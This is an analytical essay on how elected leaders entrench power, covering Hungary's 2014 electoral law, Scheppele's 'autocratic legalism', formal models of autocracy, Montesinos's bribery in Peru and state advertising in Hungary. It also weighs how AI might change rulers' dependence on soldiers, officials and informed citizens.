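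Hungary's media changed more gradually. Business people close to Fidesz bought outlets, and the state placed advertising with friendly ones. During the 2014 campaign, OSCE/ODIHR monitored five television stations and found three clearly biased. Those three stations' coverage of Fidesz was almost entirely positive, while more than half of their coverage of the left-wing alliance was negative. The government also ran advertisements almost identical to Fidesz's own. In 2018, owners friendly to Fidesz donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review.

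### How 45% of the vote became two thirds of the seats

Hungary's 2011 electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. It filled 106 seats from single-member districts, which were now decided in one round instead of two, and divided the other 93 among parties through national lists. OSCE/ODIHR reproduces the official results of the April 2014 election:

| Party or alliance | Share of list vote | District seats | List seats | Total | Share of seats |
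|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz and Christian Democrats | 45.0% | 96 | 37 | 133 | 66.8% |
| Left-wing alliance | 25.7% | 10 | 28 | 38 | 19.1% |
| Jobbik (far right) | 20.3% | 0 | 23 | 23 | 11.6% |
| LMP (green) | 5.4% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |

Fidesz won 133 of the 199 seats, the smallest number that would let it change the constitution alone, which required a two-thirds majority. If the four groups had divided all the seats in proportion to their list votes, Fidesz would have had 93. The other 40 came from the way the system treated districts.

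Most of the gain came from winning 96 of the 106 districts, or 91%. Each district had a single round of voting, which the candidate with the most votes won, even with well under half. The opposition vote was split mainly between the left and the far right, which would not cooperate with each other.

Under the old law, the list seats corrected for this. Votes for losing district candidates went to their parties' lists, which compensated parties that had won few districts. The new law kept those transfers but also transferred the votes that winners hadn't needed. If a winner had 20,000 votes and the runner-up 12,000, the winner needed only 12,001, so the other 7,999 also counted for the national list of the winner's party. OSCE/ODIHR calculated that this rule alone gave Fidesz six seats. Without them it would have had 127 seats, or 64%.

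District boundaries may have helped too. OSCE/ODIHR reported widespread allegations of gerrymandering. Several of those its observers spoke to, including international organisations, complained that the map had been drawn without enough transparency, independence or consultation. The law allowed districts to differ from the average size by up to 15%, so a vote in the smallest permitted district would count for about 1.35 times as much as a vote in the largest. Changing the map required a two-thirds majority, which made it hard for any later government to correct.

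Voting rules also differed among Hungarians abroad. About 550,000 people, most of them in neighbouring countries, had gained citizenship under a simplified procedure, and those without a home in Hungary could vote for party lists by post. Hungarians who had moved abroad for work but kept a home in the country had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate. Nearly all the postal votes went to Fidesz.

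The Center for Fundamental Rights, a Hungarian think tank, defended the election law in XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014). It argued that the system favoured whichever party was more popular, and that parliament had passed the law long before the election. It attributed the extra disproportion to the larger share of district seats, not to the transfer of winners' votes. It also calculated that the governing parties would have won 61% of the seats under the old rules.

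The first point has some merit. The old rules had exaggerated Fidesz's victory in 2010, and in April 2026 much the same rules as in 2014 gave Orbán's opponents a two-thirds majority, as Ésik (2026) reports in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*. But the defence is weaker on the 61% figure, because with that share of the seats Fidesz could have governed comfortably but could not have rewritten the constitution at will. The think tank's claim that the districts dated from 2011 is also incomplete, because parliament last amended the boundaries nine months before the vote.

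Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in 2015, regained it in 2018 with 49% of the list vote, and kept it in 2022 with 54%. The main opposition parties ran together in 2022, so a divided opposition cannot explain that result. In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections well-run and offered distinct alternatives* (2022), international observers called the contest competitive but criticised biased media, opaque campaign funding and the overlap between government and party messaging. It is harder to determine how far unequal campaigning helped Fidesz win its majority of votes.

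### Autocratic legalism

Scheppele defines autocratic legalism as elected leaders' use of their mandate and valid laws to remove the checks on their power. She credits the phrase to the political scientist Javier Corrales, who applied it to Chávez's use, abuse and selective enforcement of the law, but she puts more emphasis on the writing of new laws. Her argument depends on the difference between legalism, which requires only that a law be passed by the correct procedure, and constitutionalism, which also requires that the law keep leaders' power limited and allow them to be removed.

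A government that follows this method can usually defend each measure by naming a democracy with a similar rule. Scheppele's example is electoral districts. American politicians gerrymander, but fifty states draw their maps separately, and districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets districts vary in population by 15%, but it distributes list seats so that the parliament matches the national vote. A government that combines American gerrymandering with German variation in district size, without either country's safeguards, can keep a majority it would otherwise lose. The harm comes from the combination, so an observer who checks the rules one by one will miss it.

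The method also changes how a government treats its opponents. In Scheppele's account, they lose jobs, contracts or leases and cannot easily show that politics was the reason. Inspections of their businesses are also hard to challenge, because few courts recognise a right to operate without them. The government doesn't need to imprison critics if they give up or emigrate, and it benefits from leaving a few small newspapers and weak parties in place as evidence of tolerance.

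Leaders may have learned these techniques from one another. Putin's appointment of governors preceded Orbán's centralisation of local government, and Chávez's constituent assembly preceded one in Ecuador in 2007–08. Poland's government later targeted the constitutional court first and then the heads of the lower courts, as Hungary's had done. These similarities do not prove copying, and Scheppele says only that Chávez and Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, "may well" have given Orbán the idea of a new constitution.

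Hungary fits Scheppele's theory much better than Russia or Venezuela. Chávez summoned an assembly that Venezuela's constitution did not provide for. Scheppele writes that the new autocrats harass opponents with minor charges but do not jail them, or not for long, yet Khodorkovsky spent a decade in prison in Russia. She also counts Putin among the leaders who waited years before making structural changes. He did wait years to abolish the direct election of governors, but the authorities raided NTV's parent company within a week of his inauguration.

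A sceptic could object that almost any reform looks sinister if a critic can choose which other reforms to combine it with. Scheppele's answer is to look for a sustained attack on the institutions whose job is to check the leader. That is a reasonable warning sign, but it requires judging intentions, and the outcome was already fairly clear in her main cases.

### Is there a common order?

The leaders of Russia, Venezuela and Hungary seem to have first taken control of courts, prosecutors and election officials, then the media, then the money that could finance opponents, and finally the electoral rules, though the dates only partly fit this order.

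| Country | Referees | Media | Money | Electoral rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Largely dependent on the president before 2000 | 2000–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
| Venezuela | 1999–2004 | 2004–07 | 2002–03 | 1999 and 2009 |
| Hungary | 2010–13 | 2010–18 | Gradually from 2010 | 2011–13 |

Russia follows the order if Putin inherited compliant prosecutors and courts. In Venezuela, the rules for electing the constituent assembly came first because Chávez needed them to replace the judges so quickly. He then secured the oil money before he moved against RCTV. Hungary passed its electoral law before most of its media consolidation.

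In all three countries, leaders took control of the courts and other oversight bodies before making their most aggressive moves against private owners. Gusinsky, Khodorkovsky and RCTV all needed a domestic judge willing to rule against the government, and the international rulings in their favour came years too late to save their companies. The order of the other steps depended on what each leader already had the power to do. In a later essay, *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, Scheppele argues that a single-chamber parliamentary system such as Hungary's leaves the courts as almost the only check, while a collapsing party system such as Venezuela's lets an untested outsider sweep an election.

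The leader succeeded in all three of these cases, so they cannot show how often the sequence works. Poland's ruling party lacked the votes to amend the constitution, and after protests in 2017 the president vetoed two of its three bills on the judiciary. In Ecuador, Correa failed to extend his time in office and left in 2017.

### The United States compared

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, compared the United States since Donald Trump's return to office with seven other backsliding countries, including Hungary, India, Poland and Turkey. It concluded that Trump's political project fits the general model of executive aggrandizement. *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power* (Carothers, 2026) gives the same three-part account. Trump has asserted control over the whole executive branch, including agencies and a civil service that were traditionally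 nonpartisan. He has tried to sideline Congress, attacked courts that rule against him and sought to take over functions of the states, such as running elections. He has also punished critics outside government, including media companies, law firms and universities.

Trump has concentrated more on the executive branch than most of the other leaders did, and by some measures he has moved faster. His focus makes sense because a prime minister with a two-thirds majority already controls the executive and can rewrite the constitution, while an American amendment needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Trump dismissed dozens of members of independent commissions early in his term, whereas Orbán took three years to capture one court. But Orbán had a new constitution within a year of taking office, and Trump has not changed the American one. A later president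 can reverse many of Trump's orders and dismissals more easily than a Hungarian government could remove officials with nine-year terms.

Supporters regard much of this as a lawful use of powers the Constitution gives every president. Their strongest authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent.

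Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts relied on James Madison, who argued in 1789 that officials should depend on the president and the president on the community. On this view, an independent commission is less democratic than it looks, because voters cannot remove its members, who may in practice defer to Congress. Smith (2026), also in an article titled *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the power belongs to any president, so Trump's opponents will have it when they win.

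Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach dozens of similar bodies. Congress could take back powers it had given them, but a president would probably veto such a law. The Court set a limit the same day in *Trump v. Cook* by upholding protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. That vote was five to four, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

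The defence covers only some of what Trump has done. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues in *Not every Trump move is authoritarian* that presidents have long overreached and that critics should save their alarm for real violations. But the institute still considers it illegal that, early on, he halted federal payments on his own authority and fired inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse within agencies. In 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that he had exceeded his powers by imposing many of his tariffs.

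The ruling in *Slaughter* does not refute Scheppele's argument, because a lawful measure can still help to entrench a leader, as happened in Hungary. Her argument is also not enough to condemn the ruling, since a president who fully controls the executive can still lose an election. Madison's chain of accountability from officials to the president to voters holds only while people outside the president's control count the votes, decide the lawsuits and report the news. The ruling has already made it riskier for executive branch officials to defy the president. Before 2025, a commissioner who did so could expect to serve out a seven-year term, but the president can now dismiss that commissioner the same day.

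## Models of what a ruler needs from other people

Putin could jail Russia's richest man because he needed businessmen as a group but no single one of them. Political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of such dependence. They make assumptions about what a ruler and other people want and can do, then work out how each would behave. A researcher can use such a model to calculate what would follow if advanced AI changed one of its quantities, such as the number of supporters a ruler needs or the cost of watching opponents, but not to determine whether AI will change that quantity.

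### The price of loyalty

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two co-authors developed selectorate theory, which starts from the sizes of two groups. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines the selectorate, S, as everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, W, as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. In a democracy, they are roughly the adult citizens and a majority of the voters.

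A set of lecture slides, the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), works through a simplified version. The leader controls a budget R and falls if even one member of the coalition defects to a rival. The leader can promise current supporters that they will keep their places. The rival cannot credibly promise anyone a place, so each member of the selectorate has the same chance, W/S, of ending up in the rival's coalition. If the rival offered to share out the whole budget, each member of that coalition would get R/W. A supporter who is thinking of defecting can therefore expect

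$$\frac{W}{S}\times\frac{R}{W}=\frac{R}{S}$$

The leader has to pay each of the W supporters slightly more than R/S, which costs about RW/S in total and leaves the leader with about R(1 − W/S).

Suppose the budget is 100 and the selectorate has 1,000 members. Each supporter then costs 0.1. A leader who needs 100 supporters pays out 10 and keeps 90, while a leader who needs only 10 pays out 1 and keeps 99. The ten remaining supporters each earn no more than before, because although a rival could now promise each coalition member 10 instead of 1, a defector would be only a tenth as likely to receive it.

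The rest of the population has more to lose from a small coalition. Suppose clean water costs 50 to provide and is worth 1 to each citizen. A rival would promise it, so the leader must either provide it or compensate supporters for going without. With 100 supporters, compensation would cost 100, so the leader provides the water, spends 55 in all and keeps 45. With 10 supporters, compensation costs only 10, so the leader doesn't provide the water, spends 10.5 in all and keeps 89.5, even though the water is worth far more to the public than it costs.

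A larger selectorate also makes supporters easier to replace. If it doubles to 2,000 while the leader still needs 100 supporters, the cost of their loyalty falls from 10 to 5. This suggests one reason a ruler might keep elections. If everyone can vote but the ruler needs only a few people's support, those few have many potential replacements.

AI could lower W if it did the work of officials or officers whose support the ruler now needs. The formula then predicts a richer ruler and fewer public services. But the example assumed the fall from 100 supporters to 10, and the theory does not imply that such a fall is likely. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), a review of the field, points out that selectorate theory takes institutions as given and studies their consequences. AI could replace thousands of clerks without changing W, because a ruler who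 can easily hire another clerk does not need any particular one. W could also rise if the ruler came to depend on the engineers who maintain the AI or the foreign firms that supply its chips.

The simple version of the theory assumes that nobody outside the coalition can revolt, and it takes the government's budget as given. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, adds both revolt and sources of revenue. A leader who fears revolution can suppress free assembly and information, which would help people organise, or can placate the public with better services. The choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from, which connects the theory to the resource curse.

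### Rivalry inside the coalition

Selectorate theory also treats supporters as individuals who either stay or leave, but in practice they can combine against the leader or each other. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, which Gehlbach and colleagues explain, each member of a ruling group has some amount of power. Any faction stronger than everyone else put together can expel the others and divide the spoils, but its members can't credibly promise not to expel one another later.

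In a ruling coalition of two, the stronger member expels the weaker. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are safe from each other because, although any two could expel the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next and so refuses to take part. If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the other three have a combined power of 12, so they expel the fourth and are then safe. Acemoglu and his co-authors liken this to the fall of Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief whom other Soviet leaders removed after Stalin's death.

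While Stalin was alive, with a power of 20, the group of five was stable. The other four had a combined power of 22 and could have expelled him, but Beria would have been expelled next, so Beria had no reason to join them. Stalin could not expel all four by himself, and anyone who helped him would then have been too weak to resist him.

In this model, the effect of AI depends on which member controls it. If it raised the power of the strongest of the four from 10 to 13, that person could defeat the other three together and would no longer need any of them. The same would be true at 12.5, but at 11.5 the others would still win. A modest advantage therefore matters only when the balance is close. The model is too simple to forecast real politics, because it assumes that members know everyone's strength exactly, and nobody can measure power this precisely. But it shows why a ruler's lieutenants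 might object to an AI system that only the ruler controls, even if it threatened none of them directly.

### Why a ruler would want to be popular

Supporters in selectorate theory know what each side is offering, but in the model in *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman 2015), most people do not know whether their ruler is competent. Guriev and Treisman call rule that depends on this ignorance informational autocracy. A small informed elite can tell if the ruler is incompetent but is too weak to remove him. The public could remove him in a revolt, but it has to judge him by its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever messages from the elite get past the censors.

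In the model, national income Y has four uses:

$$Y = C + P + X + E$$

Here C is the public's living standards (including public services), P is propaganda, X is censorship, and E is what the ruler pays the elite to keep quiet. The public sees only C. The ruler can also pay for police, but unless force is very cheap, he uses it against the public only when the other methods have failed.

An incompetent ruler stays in power by appearing to be merely unlucky. Even a competent ruler can offer only low living standards when the economy does badly, so an incompetent one can offer the same low standards when it does well, spend the rest of the money on manipulation and blame circumstances for the poor results.

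Suppose this difference is 10, fully convincing propaganda would cost 20, and silencing the elite costs a quarter of what the ruler spends on propaganda. The ruler spends 8 on propaganda and 2 on the elite, so the lie has an 8 in 20, or 40%, chance of working. In the model, the relative cost of silencing the elite rises in proportion to its size. If the elite is four times as large, the ruler has to spend 5 on propaganda and 5 on the elite, and the chance falls to 25%.

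A larger informed public thus makes manipulation less attractive to a ruler, but Guriev and Treisman argue that it makes open terror less attractive still. More people can organise resistance, so the ruler has to intimidate more of them. Educated soldiers and officials are more likely to refuse to take part in a massacre. A modern economy also suffers more when entrepreneurs emigrate and investors withdraw their money. Violence damages the ruler's reputation too, because people infer that a competent ruler would not have needed it. The theory therefore predicts terror mainly in poor countries, and either democracy or informational autocracy in moderately developed ones. In highly developed countries, the elite is too large to buy or censor, and only democracy lasts.

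The theory also explains why these rulers keep elections, even though secret polls and appointed councils could supply information and share out favours with less risk. If manipulation has already made the ruler popular, an election carries little risk and turns that popularity into legitimacy. A large victory also discourages opponents more when they know that most of the votes were real.

### The evidence on falling violence

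*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) tests the theory with data on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. The data come from more than 950 sources, including truth commissions and human rights groups. There were more than ten political killings a year under 62% of the leaders who took office in the 1980s, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Allegations of torture also became less common, though 74% of the most recent group still faced them.

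Better reporting cannot explain the decline in violence, since it should have made recent rulers look more violent. Nor can a fall in the number of civil wars, because killings fell more steeply when countries that had civil wars are excluded. The figures do not establish why rulers became less violent, though Guriev and Treisman accept that the end of the Cold War and the human rights movement probably contributed. Some rulers return to open repression, as Turkey's government may have done when it detained tens of thousands of people after the failed coup of 2016.

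Opinion surveys provide a more direct test. If manipulation works, educated people should see through it more often than others. Guriev and Treisman checked this with Gallup polls from more than 120 countries between 2006 and 2017, using university education as a rough sign of being informed. Educated people and the general public rated press freedom similarly where the press was free, but where it was heavily censored, educated people were up to 8 percentage points less likely to call it free. Educated people were also less likely to approve of their country's leaders in autocracies, but not in established democracies. In autocracies they were more satisfied with their lives than other people, so general discontent doesn't explain these differences.

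These results fit the theory well, but the 8-point gap is small for a theory in which the elite knows the truth and the public does not. A poll also cannot distinguish people who fail to notice censorship from people who are afraid to mention it.

### What cheaper propaganda would do

AI might make both propaganda and censorship cheaper. In the version of Guriev and Treisman's model where the ruler censors the elite instead of bribing it, he splits his spare money equally between propaganda and censorship. Halving both prices makes his lie four times as likely to work. If only propaganda becomes cheaper, the elite becomes more expensive to bribe, because its warnings matter more when the official story is convincing. Guriev and Treisman therefore expect a shift from bribery towards censorship.

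This can only go so far, because people in the model know what the ruler can afford. If they learn that convincing lies have become cheap, they give good news less weight, and past a certain point they overthrow any ruler who delivers low living standards. A real public may be slower to adjust. Experiments on persuasion are better evidence on this than the model, which assumes that people draw the correct conclusions from what they see.

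AI might also matter by making revolt more dangerous. In the model, people rebel against a ruler they know to be incompetent only if they expect to gain more from a new ruler than they would suffer in removing the old one. Guriev and Treisman assume that this condition holds. If AI made revolt dangerous enough, it would no longer hold, and the ruler could stop spending money to stay popular. He would then have less reason to hold elections that could embarrass him. AI would therefore help preserve democratic forms if it improved propaganda, but could make them unnecessary if it improved repression.

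### Who guards the guards

A ruler who relies on force depends on the people who use it. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the numbers and equipment to put down an uprising of tens of thousands. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik, 2012) therefore calls soldiers a dictator's "repressive agent of last resort". An army strong enough to save the ruler can also overthrow him. This is known as the guardianship problem, after the Roman poet Juvenal's question "quis custodiet ipsos custodes" (who will guard the guards themselves). *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) analyses how governments decide how strong to make an army when they know it might turn on them.

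A stronger army costs a ruler more to keep loyal. Suppose a coup would succeed with probability q and give the officers the whole budget R. If they would lose nothing by failing, they will stay loyal only if the ruler pays them at least qR. With a budget of 100, the ruler must pay at least 10 to a weak army with a 10% chance of success, and at least 60 to a strong one with a 60% chance. Harsh punishment for failed plotters would lower both figures, but the stronger army would still cost more. A ruler who saves money with the weak army may be unable to suppress mass protests.

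Tunisia's president Habib Bourguiba and his successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, accepted that risk and kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. Its officers had few privileges to lose if Ben Ali fell. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff refused to help, and Ben Ali fled.

Cuba faced the opposite danger in the 1930s, when the government relied so heavily on the army to control disorder that it could not refuse the army anything. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

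Open military takeovers are most likely when the ruler faces a moderate threat from the public, according to Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013). If the threat is small, the army has no leverage. If it is overwhelming, the army gets what it wants without a coup. In between, each side tests how far it can push the other, and sometimes one of them miscalculates. In 1998 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was popular enough to force out an army chief. He tried to dismiss the next one in 1999, when he was less popular, and the army deposed him. Svolik's data on military intervention in many countries support this pattern.

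An army's privileges do not determine whether it will defend the ruler. Egypt's army was powerful and had its own businesses, yet it abandoned Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and tried to negotiate with his successors to keep its position. Many Syrian officers belonged to the Alawi minority, like the ruling Assad family. They had a strong reason to keep fighting for the regime because they feared that all Alawis would fall with it.

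Automated weapons could reduce the number of soldiers whose refusal to obey would matter. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, von Knebel (2026) concludes that military automation could make rulers less dependent on their citizens and coups less likely. Rulers often extended the vote to people they needed as soldiers, so rulers who no longer needed them would have one less reason to share power. But von Knebel doubts that drones will entirely replace military personnel in the near term. Autonomous weapons may also spread to groups outside the state, which would give rulers a new reason to fear revolt.

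Automation doesn't solve the guardianship problem unless it also settles who can command the machines. In the calculation above, q is the chance that a coup succeeds. A robot army would lower q for ordinary officers, who could no longer order troops into the streets. But it might raise q for a few technicians or commanders who could redirect the whole force at once, and the ruler would then have to buy their loyalty. The research group Forethought has considered systems with singular loyalty, which are built to obey one person. Such systems would avoid this problem only if nobody else could tamper with them.

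### Stopping opponents before they organise

A ruler who prevents protests from forming may never have to find out whether the army would shoot protesters. Preventive repression means watching, censoring or detaining opponents before they can organise. Digital technology makes this easier, but it also helps opponents find each other and plan. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models what happens when the same technology helps both sides.

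In the simplest version of the model, the government chooses a level of preventive repression, r, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of stopping the opposition before it organises. The opposition chooses a level of effort, p, which is its chance of bringing down the government if it organises. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − r)p. The model deducts r²/2t from the government's payoff and p²/2t from the opposition's, where t is the level of technology, so a higher t reduces the deduction for any given level of repression or effort.

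Each side does the best it can given what it expects from the other. For the government that means r = tp, so it represses more when it expects more opposition. For the opposition it means p = t(1 − r), so it tries less hard when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations gives

$$r=\frac{t^2}{1+t^2},\qquad p=\frac{t}{1+t^2}$$

| Technology (t) | Repression (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance the government falls |
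|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

In this model, repression always increases as technology improves. At first the government becomes more likely to fall, because opponents organise more easily and it does not yet stop many of them. Once the level of technology, t, passes about 0.58, the government becomes less likely to fall. Later, opponents begin to give up because they expect to be caught. People who thought the internet would topple dictators and people who thought it would entrench them could therefore both be right, at different levels of technology.

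The turning point should not be taken literally, because it depends on formulas that Dragu and Lupu chose for convenience, and nobody has measured t for a real country. In their general model, repression rises whatever the exact formulas, even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. The government's chance of survival clearly improves only when the technology helps the government alone. With the same simple formulas, its chance of falling is then 1/(1 + t)², which drops from 25% at t = 1 to about 6% at t = 3.

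Governments that can block some technologies and allow others can come close to this one-sided case. China's government lets its citizens use the internet, and even criticise some policies, so it learns what they are unhappy about, but it censors posts that might help them act together.

AI would probably make repression easier most where it depends mainly on human labor. Dragu and Lupu give the example of landline telephones, which governments could tap but not monitor on a large scale because someone had to listen to the calls. A system that can transcribe and search speech does much of that work. It is harder to say how much opponents would gain from the same AI. They could use it to write and plan, but a government that reads their messages would also learn about the plans.

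Guriev and Treisman attribute the decline in political killings mainly to rulers who want to look competent. Dragu and Lupu suggest from their model that better prevention may also be part of the reason. Governments commit their worst violence after people have mobilised, so a government that stops them earlier has fewer protesters to kill. A fall in visible violence is therefore poor evidence that a regime has become milder. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications for AI. If rulers hold back to protect their reputations, a scandal or a recession can still bring them down. If they hold back because nobody manages to organise, unpopularity alone may not be enough to remove them.

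Dragu and Lupu treat the government as a single actor, but a government needs people to carry out surveillance. In *Preventive Repression* (2018), Dragu and Adam Przeworski model the security agencies that do this work and find that the agents can use their position to demand a larger share of the benefits of power. This is the same guardianship problem that rulers face with soldiers. A ruler who replaced most of those agents with AI would have fewer people to pay, but would depend on the system's reports about who was dangerous. Anyone who could secretly alter those reports could protect a plotter or turn the ruler against a loyal ally.

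## Evidence on economic control

Researchers can assume a price for loyalty in their models, but rulers seldom leave records of what they pay. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's national intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, is an exception. He demanded receipts for his bribes, had many recipients sign contracts and filmed himself handing over cash. Elections had resumed in 1995, three years after Fujimori's executive coup. By 1998 Montesinos's main aim was to win Fujimori a third term, which the constitution did not allow. Peru still had courts, an elected Congress and private television, so Montesinos set about using bribes to control them.

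### The price list in Peru

*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs the bribes that Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, paid between 1998 and 2000. It draws on receipts, transcripts of 66 meetings, the findings of congressional inquiries, and interviews with officials, journalists and prosecutors.

| Group | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
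|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–1.5 million for the three largest | More than $3 million |

Television therefore cost more than five times as much as the judges and politicians put together.

Channel 2 signed over control of its news for $500,000 a month. Montesinos could review each day's programmes before they went out, and the channel could not mention a candidate without his written approval. No court was likely to enforce such a contract, so he had to give people other reasons to keep their word. He paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke the deal lost the later payments. Channel 2 also gave him a letter of credit for the same amount as each payment, which he was to destroy once the channel had done its part. The films gave him a further hold over the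 people in them.

McMillan and Zoido argue that Montesinos paid television owners so much partly because he needed every widely watched channel, but only some of the politicians and judges. In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform for him. He could ignore the other 52, so a politician who asked for too much was easy to replace. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges for a majority, and in the lower courts he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. But a single television channel that refused a bribe could broadcast the story that the others had suppressed, so each owner could demand a large share of what control was worth to Montesinos. This fits selectorate theory, in which a ruler can pay supporters less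 when he has many substitutes for them.

Television also affected whether citizens could act together. Someone who learns of a government crime gains little by protesting alone. If television reports the crime, viewers know that everyone else has heard about it too, which makes joining a protest less risky. Montesinos thought in these terms, remarking "It never existed" when the main channels ignored an opposition candidate's press conference. He did not worry about the newspaper *El Comercio*, because it printed only 80,000 copies.

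The price list is weaker evidence about which institution matters most. Television owners were rich, so a bribe the size of a judge's would hardly have tempted them, although many of their channels were deep in debt. The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those who reportedly took bribes. The totals also leave out payment in kind, such as favourable rulings, refinanced loans and government advertising. The courts were important even though judges' bribes were small. Judges on the elections board let Fujimori run for a third term, and another judge helped defeat a television owner who resisted.

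That owner was Baruch Ivcher, who held a majority of Channel 2. In 1997 the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Peruvian law did not let foreigners own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe before this happened. Acting against him hurt the regime, however, leading to demonstrations in Lima, a critical resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives and a case at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction Fujimori then rejected. Other owners knew that the government could ruin them but preferred to bribe them.

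### How a leaked tape brought down Fujimori

On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman played a videotape at a press conference in Lima. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, had taken the tape from his office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned that they would fall with him. But he had never bought Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the tape over and over. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then began to show the tape as well. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

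One channel the regime had not bought was enough to end the media's silence, as the bargaining argument predicts. But the regime was already weak. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and the blatantly rigged election that May had brought protesters onto the streets. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, survived a similar scandal the same year. Secret recordings captured him ordering officials to harass opponents and apparently discussing how to get rid of a journalist, whose headless body turned up in a forest. Thousands protested, but Kuchma outlasted the protests.

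McMillan and Zoido suggest that film also mattered in Peru. Independent newspapers had alleged corruption for years, and Montesinos had answered with denials and counter-accusations, but he could not plausibly deny a film of himself counting out money. A government in the same position today could at least claim the film was an AI fake.

The tapes had also protected Montesinos from President Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss him because Montesinos could use them to destroy his presidency. Bribery had bought the regime the cooperation of judges, politicians and owners, but it had also made Fujimori depend on Montesinos, who kept the records and himself depended on his bookkeeper.

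### Advertising and news coverage in Hungary

Montesinos supplemented his bribes with government advertising, and the state became Peru's biggest advertiser. In Hungary, government advertising was extensive enough for economists to measure what the government got in return. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs 2017) used data on advertisements in newspapers, on billboards, online and on television between 1994 and 2016. It compared the 200 largest state-owned advertisers, such as the national lottery, with the 500 largest private ones. If both groups moved their advertising to the same outlet, the reason was probably commercial, but if only the state-owned firms did, it was probably political.

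Until 2015 most right-wing media in Hungary belonged to Lajos Simicska, Viktor Orbán's former college roommate. Szeidl and Szucs studied how advertisers split their spending between Simicska's daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, and its left-wing rival. Under right-wing governments, the share that state-owned firms gave to *Magyar Nemzet* rose by 37 percentage points relative to private firms. Those governments may just have wanted to reach right-wing readers, so Szeidl and Szucs turned to events that changed an outlet's political connections much faster than its audience.

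| Event | Simicska group's share of state-owned firms' advertising | Its share of private firms' advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's business partner bought the free newspaper *Metropol* in 2011 | *Metropol* rose from about 20% to 50% of print advertising in a month | Little change |
| Fidesz won the 2010 election, a year after Simicska bought several billboard companies | Rose from about 30% to over 80% of billboard advertising | Stayed below 30% |
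| Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015 | His two dailies fell from about 60% to 20% of print advertising | Little change |

The billboards are especially informative. They carry no articles, so a government could not have chosen them because it liked their editorial line.

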